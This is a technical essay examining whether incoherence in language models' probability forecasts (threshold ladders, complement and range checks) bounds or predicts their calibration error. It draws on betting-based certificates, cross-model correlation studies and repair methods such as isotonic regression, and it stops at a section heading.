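It is easier to construct a model that is coherent but poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every film a 0.9 probability of reaching 70 and a 0.8 probability of reaching 80. These probabilities pass every coherence check, but if only 50 percent of films reach 70 and 40 percent reach 80, the model's calibration error is 0.4 at both thresholds.

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) measured how well a model can score on coherence without using any information. The benchmark puts related questions to models that, like Jev, return probabilities over fixed options, and checks whether the answers obey 50 laws. Coherence scores for 21 openly released models ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A reference program that ignored the input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, with an accuracy of 39.8 percent.

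Coherence checks also can't detect changes in the world. If critics became harsher and the model kept giving the same answers, its calibration would worsen, but any check on the answers alone would give the same result. In a simulation, Kato kept the distribution of answers fixed and changed how outcomes depended on them. The true calibration error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45, while the amount of error that could be proved without outcomes stayed the same. A result of zero on such a test therefore shows only that calibration is, in Kato's phrase, "not refuted".

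### A lower bound from the averages

Incoherent averages, on the other hand, do prove something. Suppose the tester also asks whether each film will score from 70 to 79, and the answers over a very large number of films average as follows:

- at least 70: 0.45
- 70 to 79: 0.25
- at least 80: 0.35

The last two average 0.60 together, but they describe the same films as the first. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the true shares of films for the three questions, in that order. Since f₁ = f₂ + f₃,

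(0.25 − f₂) + (0.35 − f₃) − (0.45 − f₁) = 0.15.

Each bracket is the gap between a question's average answer and its true frequency. That gap can't be larger than the question's calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps at each stated probability, so opposite gaps don't cancel. The tester therefore knows, before any of the films have come out, that the three calibration errors sum to at least 0.15 and that at least one of them is 0.05 or more.

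A bettor can make the same average of 0.15 per film with the three-ticket bet from the oil ladder, by buying the "at least 70" ticket and selling the other two.

In the typed-decision audit, exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so a third of the single-label statements were true. Li and colleagues found that Jev gave those statements an average probability of 0.380. Its calibration error on them was therefore at least 0.047 in that sample, whichever labels were right.

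Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one, but the sum was off by an average of 0.064, ignoring direction. Li and colleagues report that the sum was too high by 0.054 on average when overshoots and undershoots offset each other, and only this smaller figure can be used in the bound on calibration error. For Qwen's next-word probabilities, the sum was too low by 0.264 on average, so its calibration error on either the statements or the negations must have been at least half the shortfall, or about 0.13.

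### How much the bettor may see

A cleverer bettor can sometimes prove more, by staking differently on different answers. Kato distinguishes bettors by the information their stakes may use. Since the outcomes are unknown, each film counts at whatever outcome would be worst for the bettor. The average profit is then a lower bound on a particular kind of calibration error:

| What the stake on a question may depend on | What the profit is a lower bound on |
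|---|---|
| nothing, so the bets are the same for every film | the gap between the average answer and the overall frequency |
| the model's answer to that question | ordinary calibration error, which compares films given the same answer to that question |
| all the model's answers about the film | the error left when comparing only films with the same complete set of answers |

We call these the averages bound, the single-answer bound and the whole-set bound. Each is the best possible when the model gives only finitely many different sets of answers. The largest profit then equals the smallest error possible under any pattern of outcomes, so no one can prove a larger error from the answers and the logic alone.

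Kato separates the three with an event and its complement. In film terms, suppose a model's answers come in four kinds, each making up a quarter of the films:

| At least 80 | Below 80 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The average answer is 0.5 to both questions. These sum to one, so the averages bound is 0.

A bettor who sees both answers buys both tickets when the answers sum to less than one and sells both when they sum to more. With half a unit on each question, the profits in the four rows are 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and their average is the whole-set bound, 3/16.

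Now suppose each stake may depend only on the answer to its own question. In the last two rows the same bets still work, because the prices 0.75 and 0.25 each occur with only one kind of film. But in the first two rows "below 80" costs 0.50 both times. The bettor would like to buy it in one row and sell it in the other, and cannot tell the rows apart from that price. The best choice is to make no bet on "below 80" at 0.50. Buying "at least 80" for nothing, or selling it for 1, can never lose money, but in the worst case it earns nothing either. The average profit is

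(0 + 0 + 0.125 + 0.125) / 4 = 1/16.

To see that no larger single-answer bound is possible, suppose films reach 80 exactly when the model gives "at least 80" a probability of 1. Its answers to that question are then perfect. "Below 80" is true for half of the films given 0.50, all of those given 0.75, and none of those given 0.25. The model's probability is off by 0.25 in each of the last two groups, which together make up half the films, so this question has a calibration error of 0.125. The average error over the two questions is exactly 1/16.

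So a tester who reported the average distance to the nearest coherent answers as a calibration error would claim an error of 3/16, three times what can be proved. The mean guaranteed betting profit of Andrews and Sarkar can exceed the calibration error too, because their bettor also sees the complete set of answers. In the example where half the films had reversed rungs, the mean guaranteed profit is 0.125 and the calibration error is zero.

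The bounds also leave out anything the tester knows beyond the logic of the questions. Kato imagines a predictor for a fair die. When asked to choose among all six faces, it picks one at random and gives it a probability of 0.83, but when asked about any face separately, it gives 1/6. A tester who knows the die is fair can see that 0.83 is far too high, but the single-answer bound is still zero because the answers alone are consistent with the chosen face coming up 83 percent of the time.

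### No single question to blame

The film averages of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.35 prove an error somewhere among three questions. Any of these sets of true frequencies would account for it:

| Question | Average answer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| at least 80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In case 1 the whole error lies in "at least 70", in case 2 it lies in "70 to 79", and in case 3 each question is off by 0.05.

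Kato proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable. For any question whose event is neither certain nor impossible, some pattern of outcomes makes the event happen exactly as often as the model states, so that all the error falls on the other questions. Asking more questions can raise the bound on error for the whole set, but it never produces a bound for that one question. A threshold that is certain to be met, such as "at least 0 percent", is an exception, because any probability below one is wrong whatever the outcomes are.

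The minimum error proven for a set of questions can be larger than the sum of the minimums proven for each question separately. An answer of 0.8 to "at least 80" doesn't prove any error on its own, nor does an answer of 0.8 to "below 80". But the two probabilities should sum to 1 and instead sum to 1.6, so the average error is at least 0.3 per question.

To show that the answers to one question are miscalibrated, the tester has to assume something about the answers to the others. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two forecasters of an investment. One says 10 percent half the time and 70 percent the other half, an average of 40 percent, while the other always says 50 percent. Their averages differ, so they cannot both be calibrated, and if the second is known to be calibrated, the first is not. On the film ladder, a tester might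 have found, on older films with known scores, that the model's answers to "70 to 79" and "at least 80" were calibrated. If the tester assumes they are also calibrated on the new films, then 60 percent of those films will reach 70, and the calibration error on "at least 70" is at least 0.15.

### Why rounding can make the bound jump

A weakness of the single-answer bound is that it falls to zero if we keep only the first two rows of the four-row example. Half the films then get answers of 0 and 0.50, and the other half get 1 and 0.50. The price of "below 80" is always 0.50, so the bettor can't use it.

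Suppose the model instead gives "below 80" a probability of 0.499 when its other answer is 0, and 0.501 when its other answer is 1. The bettor can then recognize the kind of film from that probability alone, and buys at 0.499 and sells at 0.501. The bound rises from zero to 0.2505. Rounding the answers to two decimal places returns it to zero.

Both figures are calculated correctly. Calibration error groups cases by the exact answer, so a difference of 0.002 is enough to split one group into two. For the same reason, Kato treats a model with rounded answers as a different predictor with its own calibration error.

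Kato fixes this by limiting how fast a stake may change as the answer changes. Stakes run from −1 to 1. If a stake can change by at most 0.02 for each 0.01 of probability, the stakes at 0.499 and 0.501 must be nearly the same, and the profit is only about 0.0005. This bound changes smoothly with the answers. It may be far smaller than the exact bound, but it is above zero whenever the exact bound is. No bound that changes smoothly is guaranteed to stay within a fixed fraction of the exact one.

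### A test on real predictors

Kato then tried the method on four predictors, using a preregistered design: Jev; Eikos-4B, a small open-weight decision model; Qwen3.5-4B, the general language model from which Eikos was made; and a text classifier built on the older model DeBERTa. The task was to sort texts from two public collections: AG News articles into four topics, and DBpedia encyclopedia entries into fourteen subjects.

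For each text, a predictor chose among all the labels and also judged separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. For DBpedia entries, it also judged some groups of labels, such as "an animal or a plant". This produced 12 probabilities per news article and 47 per DBpedia entry.

The program bet on the texts in order. It fixed its stakes before each text, using only the answers to earlier ones, and then scored the bet as if the least favourable label were correct. It used the running profits to compute a lower confidence bound on calibration error, which Kato calls a certificate. The chance that any of the seven certificates was too high was at most 5 percent, even if someone checked them continuously.

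All seven came out positive. Since the correct labels were available, Kato could also estimate the calibration error in the ordinary way:

| Predictor and texts | Certificate, without labels | Estimate, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, news | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| DeBERTa, news | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Eikos, news | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5, news | 0.185 | 0.217 |
| DeBERTa, encyclopedia | 0.032 | 0.050 |
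| Eikos, encyclopedia | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5, encyclopedia | 0.194 | 0.215 |

Kato stopped testing the eighth combination, Jev on the encyclopedia entries, after a pilot of 200 texts. The estimated effect was 0.0128, just short of the 0.013 that the registered plan required for going further.

The certificates recovered between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error, which is a large share for a method that uses no labels. They are less useful for comparisons, because one lower bound can be smaller than another even when the error it bounds is larger. For example, Jev on news has a lower certificate than DeBERTa on the encyclopedia, but a higher estimated error.

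Most of what the method found was already visible in the average answers. When Kato restricted the program to the same bets on every text, the bound was slightly higher than the certificate in five of the seven cases, equal in one, and lower in one (0.061 against 0.070, for DeBERTa on news). Constant bets can't prove more in the long run, but they take less data to learn. This suggests that a test of ladders could start with the simple step of averaging the answers to each question, then checking the order of the rungs and the sums of the ranges.

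The exact single-answer bound was also unstable in these data. DeBERTa almost never gave the same probability twice, so each answer practically identified its text. Calculated directly from the sample, DeBERTa's single-answer bound equalled its whole-set bound. On the encyclopedia entries it was 0.052, above the error of 0.050 estimated from the labels, though a valid lower bound should not exceed the true error. Predictors that often repeated answers did not show this inflation.

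The study shows that the method works on classification, with one predictor of each type and two sets of texts. It included no thresholds or forecasts, and nobody has yet computed such a certificate from ladders.

### What a ladder study would need

A ladder study would first need far more ladders than existing tests have used. In the simplest version of Kato's method, with a number of items T fixed in advance, the tester subtracts a safety margin from the average profit. At the setting Kato tabulates, the margin is

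√(2 ln 40 / T).

This is 0.86 for 10 ladders, 0.27 for 100, 0.086 for 1,000 and 0.027 for 10,000. Filbry and colleagues used ten ladders per model, which could therefore prove almost nothing about calibration, even if all ten contained violations.

The continuous version used in the study does better when errors are large and consistent. It already gave Qwen3.5 a bound of 0.117 after the pilot's 200 news articles. Small errors still take many items to detect. In Kato's simulations, a true bound of 0.03 typically took about 2,000 items, and one of 0.013 took about 5,600.

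Violations can prove only slight miscalibration in the most coherent models. The guaranteed betting profit equals the largest change needed in any answer, so the average change per question can't exceed it. If the mean profit of 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar found for GPT-OSS-120B is typical of that model, none of the three bounds can exceed 0.0021 when all questions count equally. A tester would need a very large number of ladders to prove any miscalibration this way, and the model might still be badly calibrated.

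Every ladder must also have the same logical structure, and the tester must fix the questions and their weights beforehand. Stock returns measured in standard deviations meet this condition, since the same 14 questions apply to every stock. The list of possible outcomes must be complete, including the possibility that a film never receives a score. In one of Kato's simulations, leaving out one possible outcome gave a perfectly calibrated and coherent predictor a bound of 0.2.

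Independence is harder to arrange. The calibrated model described earlier answers the 80 rung perfectly and always gives the 70 rung 0.5. If a tester asks it about ten films and eight are hits, its answers average 0.8 for the upper rung and 0.5 for the lower one. These averages are incoherent, although the model is perfectly calibrated. With thousands of unrelated films, the share of hits would settle near one half and the problem would disappear.

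If the quantities are related, adding more ladders might not bring the average probabilities for the two rungs closer together. Suppose the ladders cover crude oil, petrol, heating oil and a thousand energy shares, all on the same day. A single piece of news could lead the model to give the upper rung a probability of 1 and the lower rung 0.5 on every ladder. The averages would then be 1 and 0.5, however many ladders the tester added.

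Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If *n* ladders come in groups of *k*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ladders. A thousand ladders from ten dates, with a correlation of 0.2 within each date, are worth only about 48.

To account for this, Andrews and Sarkar computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole dates, keeping both stocks for each date together. Such corrections work poorly when there are only a few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual clustered standard errors are then too small. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small evaluations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. If all the ladders come from one date, no method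 can use them to estimate how much the results would differ on another date.

Adding more dates to the stock-return test helps less than one might expect, because prompts for the same stock on neighbouring trading days would share 59 of their 60 past returns, and a year contains only about four non-overlapping periods of 60 trading days. Mixing unrelated quantities, such as film scores, river levels and football attendance, would work better. The thresholds for each quantity would be the values it has exceeded on 75, 50 and 25 percent of past occasions. All the questions would then have the same structure, and any error the averages revealed would apply to the mixture as a whole.

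## Whether less coherent models forecast worse

Three studies have compared models' coherence with their Brier scores, and in each, less coherent models tended to forecast worse. This correlation is hard to interpret because the Brier score measures more than calibration error, and each study compared only 9 to 15 forecasters. A correlation across models also does not show that any one model is less reliable on the ladders where its probabilities are incoherent.

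### The correlations across models

Paleka and colleagues made the first of these comparisons, on models from 2024. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024. From these they built groups of related questions for ten logical checks, with 500 groups per check (50 for the most expensive model), and put every question to each forecaster separately. The forecasters were eight language models, six of them tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer. They dropped any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question, because very bad ones would have inflated the correlation. That left 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions.

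A positive figure in the table means that forecasters with larger violations had worse Brier scores. In each cell, the first figure uses the logarithmic betting profit and the second uses the statistical score.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: if A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Additivity: "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
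| Complement: A and "not A" sum to one | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Conditional: A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

Only one of the 40 correlations for single checks, the 0.92, exceeds 0.9. The correlations for the Consequence check, which corresponds to monotonicity on a ladder, are modest. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8, and the real uncertainty is larger because several forecasters are versions of the same model.

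Additivity, the rule for range questions, did better, at least on the news questions. If A is "at least 80 dollars" and "A or B" is "at least 70 dollars", then "B but not A" is "at least 70 but less than 80 dollars".

These differences may arise because some checks detect vague answers and others don't. Answering 0.5 to every question, like giving a flat ladder, passes the Consequence and complement checks but fails additivity. It also fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Only three of the ten checks detect such answers, and by the betting score those three have the highest correlations on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions. If it is real, these checks partly detect hedging, which also produces poor Brier scores.

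The news questions have their own weakness, described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions written from them afterwards often contain clues to the answer. A model may get a low Brier score on such questions partly by picking up those clues, and coherence would not predict that skill.

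Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relation on their 14 questions about stock returns. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between the mean guaranteed betting profit and the mean Brier score was 0.91. The profits differed by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157. With 100 stock-days, 101 of the 105 pairs of models could be separated by profit, but only 32 by Brier score.

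Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both measures use the same answers and incoherence directly raises the Brier score. Moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set lowers its total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes, whatever the outcome. Mistral Small's mean profit is 0.1994, so its incoherence adds at least 0.1994² / 14, or 0.0028, to its Brier score, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models.

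FutureSearch compared nine research agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The agents searched a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. FutureSearch's measure of incoherence covers much more than violations of the probability rules. A reviewing model reads an agent's forecasts in date order, looks for combinations that don't make sense, and revises them. The score is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewing model moves a forecast. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives 8 percent to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine and 7 percent to an invasion of Austria. These forecasts break no probability rule, but they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly invade Austria.

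Probabilities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.20 and 0.19 on the oil ladder would be a similar case. They are in the right order, but they imply a 69 percent chance of a price in the seventies and only a 1 percent chance for each adjacent range.

Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between points moved and the Brier score was 0.85. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 came first on both measures, with 0.96 points moved per question, and one built on Claude Sonnet 5 came last on both, with 2.04. Much of the correlation depends on those two agents. Among the other seven, it works out to about 0.68, which is not statistically significant for so few agents. The coherence measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the Brier score separated 22.

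Letting a model decide what is plausible is also a problem, because judging plausibility is a kind of forecasting. If the reviewing model is good, an agent's distance from the reviewer's opinion partly measures the agent's accuracy, even when the agent's forecasts fit together. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. The company's *The shared world model behind every forecast* explains that the same review is a feature of the forecasting service it sells.

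More coherent people also seem to forecast better. FutureSearch summarizes research finding that people whose probabilities fit together across related questions are more accurate on each question, and that giving coherent people more weight in a crowd forecast beats a simple average by up to 30 percent. The 30 percent figure is a best case, and the summary gives no sample sizes. People who take more care or are better with numbers would probably be both more coherent and more accurate, so, as with models, it is unclear whether coherence itself improves accuracy.

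### Calibration and discrimination

A model can have a poor Brier score because its probabilities don't match the frequencies of events, or because it can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Murphy with separating the two in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let nₖ of the N forecasts state pₖ, let oₖ be the share of those events that happen, and let o be the share of all events that happen. Then

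Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum, called reliability, is a squared version of calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures discrimination. It is subtracted because a good forecaster sorts events into groups with different frequencies. The last term depends only on the events.

The model from the first section assigns a probability of 0.7 to a hundred questions, of which 60 come true, and 0.2 to another hundred, of which 25 come true. Its reliability term is 0.006, its resolution is 0.031 and the last term is 0.244, for a Brier score of about 0.22. A model that gives 0.425 for all two hundred questions has perfect calibration but no resolution, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.244. If the first model were also more coherent, coherence would go with a better Brier score but worse calibration.

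*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the overall completion rate. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, lowered the score to 0.148. The curve doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the whole improvement came from calibration.

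All three studies that correlate coherence with forecast quality report only the Brier score. The stock-return study probably comes closest to measuring calibration, because next-day returns are hard to predict and leave little room for discrimination. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always gave the probabilities implied by that distribution would score about 0.205 on the 14 questions, near the middle of the range that Andrews and Sarkar found. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how well they reproduce stable frequencies.

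Kato's test on text classification comes closest to directly comparing incoherence with calibration error. In each of the two text collections, ranking the predictors by their label-free certificates gives the same order as ranking them by calibration error estimated from the labels. However, the test covered only four predictors, and a certificate is not a violation score.

### Is general capability behind both?

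A better model may simply make fewer mistakes of every kind, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The Consequence check correlated slightly less strongly with Brier scores than the exam did (0.51 or 0.52 on the platform questions, and 0.21 or 0.30 on the news questions), while the ten checks together correlated more strongly.

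Whether a check adds anything to the exam depends on how closely the two are related. Write C for violations, B for the Brier score and M for exam errors. The correlation between C and B with M held fixed is

(r_CB − r_CM · r_BM) / √((1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_BM²)).

For the Consequence check on the platform questions, r_CB is 0.51 and r_BM is 0.55. The paper does not give r_CM, but the remaining correlation would be 0.14 if r_CM were 0.8 and 0.43 if it were 0.3.

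Some experiments suggest that improving a model's accuracy is more likely to increase its coherence than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for accurate forecasts. The training did not target consistency, but it also reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

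General capability can't fully explain the link between coherence and accuracy, though. In the stock-return study, GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer and generally stronger models such as Claude Opus 5. Because the rank correlation between coherence and Brier score was 0.91 across 15 models, it must also have been among the seven best by Brier score. Both results could come from a narrower skill, correctly counting how many of the 60 past returns fall in each range. A model that does this will give answers that fit together and are close to the true frequencies. Feng also found large differences in coherence among 14 decision models of similar accuracy, all built on text-generating language models. Their accuracy ranged from 82.4 to 89.2 percent, while their coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9.

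More capable models also do not always forecast better. In the strategy-game study by Merrill and colleagues, models forecast a distribution for each quantity by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Four of the quantities, such as a civilization's treasury or territory, often fell after a period of growth. For these four, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.50 by the CRPS at the longest horizon. When the researchers turned the same distributions into yes-or-no forecasts at a conventional threshold, the correlation was +0.50 by the Brier score.

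A ladder with rungs far into the upper tail should behave more like the CRPS than like a Brier score at one threshold. Checking coherence would not have revealed the bad forecasts, because as long as the five points are in order, they define a single distribution, and any rungs and ranges calculated from it fit together perfectly.

Merrill and colleagues found the same problem outside the games. In simulated epidemics, where fast growth ends in a crash, the correlation between model capability and forecast quality was −0.62. In a control with linear growth and the same kind of crash, it was +0.61. On 1,339 series of American measles cases from before the vaccine, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize prices,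 dismissed it, and gave medians roughly seven million times too high.

The effect did not appear for influenza, and it reversed for COVID-19 when the prompt named the country and the starting date. But the three coherence studies used the Brier score, and none tested quantities chosen for this kind of growth, so they don't establish that a similar correlation holds on tall ladders for epidemics or prices.

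### Looking inside one model

Correlations across models don't show which of a single model's ladders to distrust. Suppose one model violates additivity by about 0.02 on every ladder and another by about 0.10, and the second is worse calibrated throughout. Incoherence would then identify the worse model, but within either model, the ladders with slightly larger violations might be no worse than the rest.

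A simple comparison of coherent and incoherent ladders within one model can also mislead. The decision model Jev's answers were least coherent when its probabilities were near the middle of the scale. If other models show the same pattern, their incoherent ladders will have worse Brier scores even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because a calibrated answer of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a calibrated answer of 0.05 has one of 0.0475.

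FutureSearch provides the closest thing to positive evidence within models. The Brier score improved by an average of 0.0048 on the forecasts that its reviewing model changed, so those forecasts contained correctable errors. But part of the improvement may have come from the reviewer's own knowledge. Yuan and colleagues used two different methods to remove every violation from the same GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers. One method improved the Brier score by 2.79 percent, and the other worsened it by 3.98 percent.

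Correcting a model's calibration can make its probabilities incoherent. Suppose that across all of a model's questions, events given a probability of 0.2 happen only 10 percent of the time. Platt scaling will turn each 0.2 into roughly 0.1. If the model had given 0.2 to each of five ranges that cover every possible oil price, the five probabilities now sum to 0.5 instead of 1. The scaling does keep probabilities in order, because its curve never falls. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their forecaster, its violations of the summing rules grew by 27.8 percent. The scaling was meant to improve the forecasts, but the Brier score also became 1.68 percent worse on the test questions.

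The most direct contrary evidence comes from factual questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, developed a set of tests called CoherenceBench and applied it to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured the model's confidence in three ways:

- They asked it to write down the probability that its answer was correct.
- They asked whether the answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of those two words.
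- They asked the question 16 times and took the share of runs that gave the same answer.

The third method was the best calibrated. Its root-mean-square calibration error on 1,500 questions was 0.251, compared with 0.778 for the written probabilities and 0.700 for the true-or-false method. It also violated an order rule on 31.0 percent of the two-step questions tested, such as finding a person and then that person's birthplace. The rule is that answering both steps correctly can't be more probable than answering the second step correctly after being told the first answer. Some of the violations must be sampling noise, because a share of 16 runs varies by chance.

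The poorly calibrated methods looked better on this check. Matta and colleagues report violations on only 4.9 percent of questions for these methods, which they attribute to saturation. A model that is almost certain of every answer has little room to give a harder question a higher probability than an easier one.

A check on sums gave the opposite result. When the 16 runs produced several different answers to one question, the model was often nearly certain of each. The probabilities should have summed to one, but the sum was off by an average of 5.055 for the written probabilities and 4.132 for the true-or-false method. The agreement method always passes this check because its shares must sum to one. So whether incoherence goes with good or bad calibration in this study depends on which coherence rule is tested. This is another reason to include range questions in ladders, especially for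 a model that gives many answers close to zero or one.

Matta and colleagues also tested smaller samples of questions on other models. Five models have both a calibration error and an order-violation rate for the agreement method:

| Model | Calibration error | Order violations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.271 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.318 | 23.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.364 | 14.3% |
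| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.365 | 28.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.507 | 22.5% |

The rank correlation is −0.5, so the better calibrated models tended to violate order more often. This is weak evidence of a negative relation, because there are only five models, the standard errors imply that each violation rate comes from about 14 to 40 questions, and the two columns come from different sets of questions. But it is the only comparison across language models that uses both calibration error and an order check, and it does not support the idea that violations indicate poor calibration.

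In tests by Matta and colleagues, changes that reduced a model's calibration error had mixed effects on its coherence. Telling LLaMA 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also cut the average violation of the product rule, which ties the probability of a two-step answer to the probabilities of its steps, from 0.244 to 0.144. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences cut its calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made its product-rule violations 15 percent larger. These results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion that common ways of reducing calibration error "leave structural violations unchanged".

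### A test that could settle it

A decisive test would show whether a single model's least coherent ladders are also its worst calibrated. The tester would choose one version of a model, one prompt and one reasoning setting, and write thousands of ladders on mostly unrelated quantities that resolve within weeks. Before questioning the model, the tester would publish the questions, the coherence score, the groups to compare and the planned analysis. The model would answer each rung and range question in a separate session, and the tester would record every ladder's guaranteed betting profit before any outcome was known. Using only future events would rule out leaked answers, which could make a model look both coherent and accurate.

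Calibration error can't be measured on a single ladder, so the tester would have to group the ladders by coherence, say into quarters, and compare calibration between the quarters. The comparison should be between answers with the same stated probability, because incoherence may be more common near 0.5. Each quarter should also have a similar mix of subjects, since a model's answers on one subject, such as river levels, might be both incoherent and poorly informed.

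This takes a lot of data. If a model gives *m* answers of 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency will still differ from 0.5 by about 0.4 / √m on average, which is 0.056 for 50 answers and 0.018 for 500. With four quarters, five levels of stated probability and 500 answers for each combination, the tester needs 10,000 ladders. Asking about three rungs and two ranges per ladder, five times each, would take 250,000 queries. This is practical, since Andrews and Sarkar made 365,100 in total.

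A more sensitive version of the test would predict the direction of the error. In the oil example with seven answers, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to a price of at least 80 dollars, and the nearest coherent set gives it 0.517. If incoherence reveals real errors, rungs that the coherent set moves down should come true less often than the model stated. If the corrections were right on average, about 300 unrelated rungs, each near 0.5 and moved down by 0.08, would be enough to detect the difference 80 percent of the time. For corrections of 0.002, the mean profit of GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 490,000 rungs. The test therefore needs a model whose answers are often incoherent.

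Simulated quantities could help test this, because the tester can calculate their correct probabilities. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses such probabilities to measure both how much a model's reports disagree with one another and how far they are, taken together, from the correct values. On a ladder of thresholds, the tester could measure the error at every rung without waiting for an outcome, and a few hundred ladders might be enough to see whether larger coherence violations go with larger errors. The result might not carry over to real events, where the model has to judge what evidence matters.

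A separate comparison across models could test whether coherence violations predict calibration error after controlling for general capability. Each model would answer the same ladders and have an independent capability score. Merrill and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent probability takes about 30 models, at least twice the number compared in any of the three coherence studies. The ladders should extend well into the upper tail, and the tester should report the CRPS alongside calibration error.

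Some questions for testing longer horizons already exist. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 groups of related questions, built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone who records a model's answers now can score their coherence immediately and compare it with the outcomes once the questions resolve.

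## Repairing incoherent answers and training models to avoid them

A tester can make a model's answers coherent without knowing the outcome. Doing so also lowers their total squared error, provided the questions have the logical relations that the repair assumes. The measured gains in accuracy are mostly small, though, and after such repair or training, a model's answers can pass a coherence test even if the model has no more information about the quantity.

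### Pooling rungs that are out of order

The simplest repair for a ladder is isotonic regression. It finds the correctly ordered sequence closest to the stated one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The usual method is to go along the ladder and average any neighbours that are out of order. The oil model gave 0.80, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.20 to the rungs at 60, 70, 80 and 90 dollars:

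1. 0.80 and 0.55 are in order, so they stay.
2. 0.55 and 0.60 are reversed, so both become their average, 0.575.
3. The new value is still below 0.80, so the first rung needs no change.
4. 0.575 and 0.20 are in order, so the repaired ladder is 0.80, 0.575, 0.575 and 0.20.

The third step matters because pooling can create a new reversal. If the 60-dollar rung had been 0.56, the pooled value of 0.575 would have exceeded it, and all three rungs would have been pooled to 0.57.

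The summed squared error on the two pooled rungs falls wherever the price ends up:

| Final price (dollars) | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 70 | 0.66250 | 0.66125 | 0.00125 |
| 70 to below 80 | 0.56250 | 0.51125 | 0.05125 |
| 80 or more | 0.36250 | 0.36125 | 0.00125 |

The reduction is largest when the price is in the seventies, because the model had given the false 80-dollar claim a higher probability than the true 70-dollar claim.

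A repair can still make a single rung worse. If oil ends below 70 dollars, raising that rung from 0.55 to 0.575 increases its squared error, and the improvement on the 80-dollar rung only slightly outweighs the increase. Yuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a repair moves two reversed rungs from 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.45 each. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both answers improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was exactly right and the repair makes it wrong. The total squared distance from the truth still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who needs only the first answer is worse off.

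### Why the total error cannot rise

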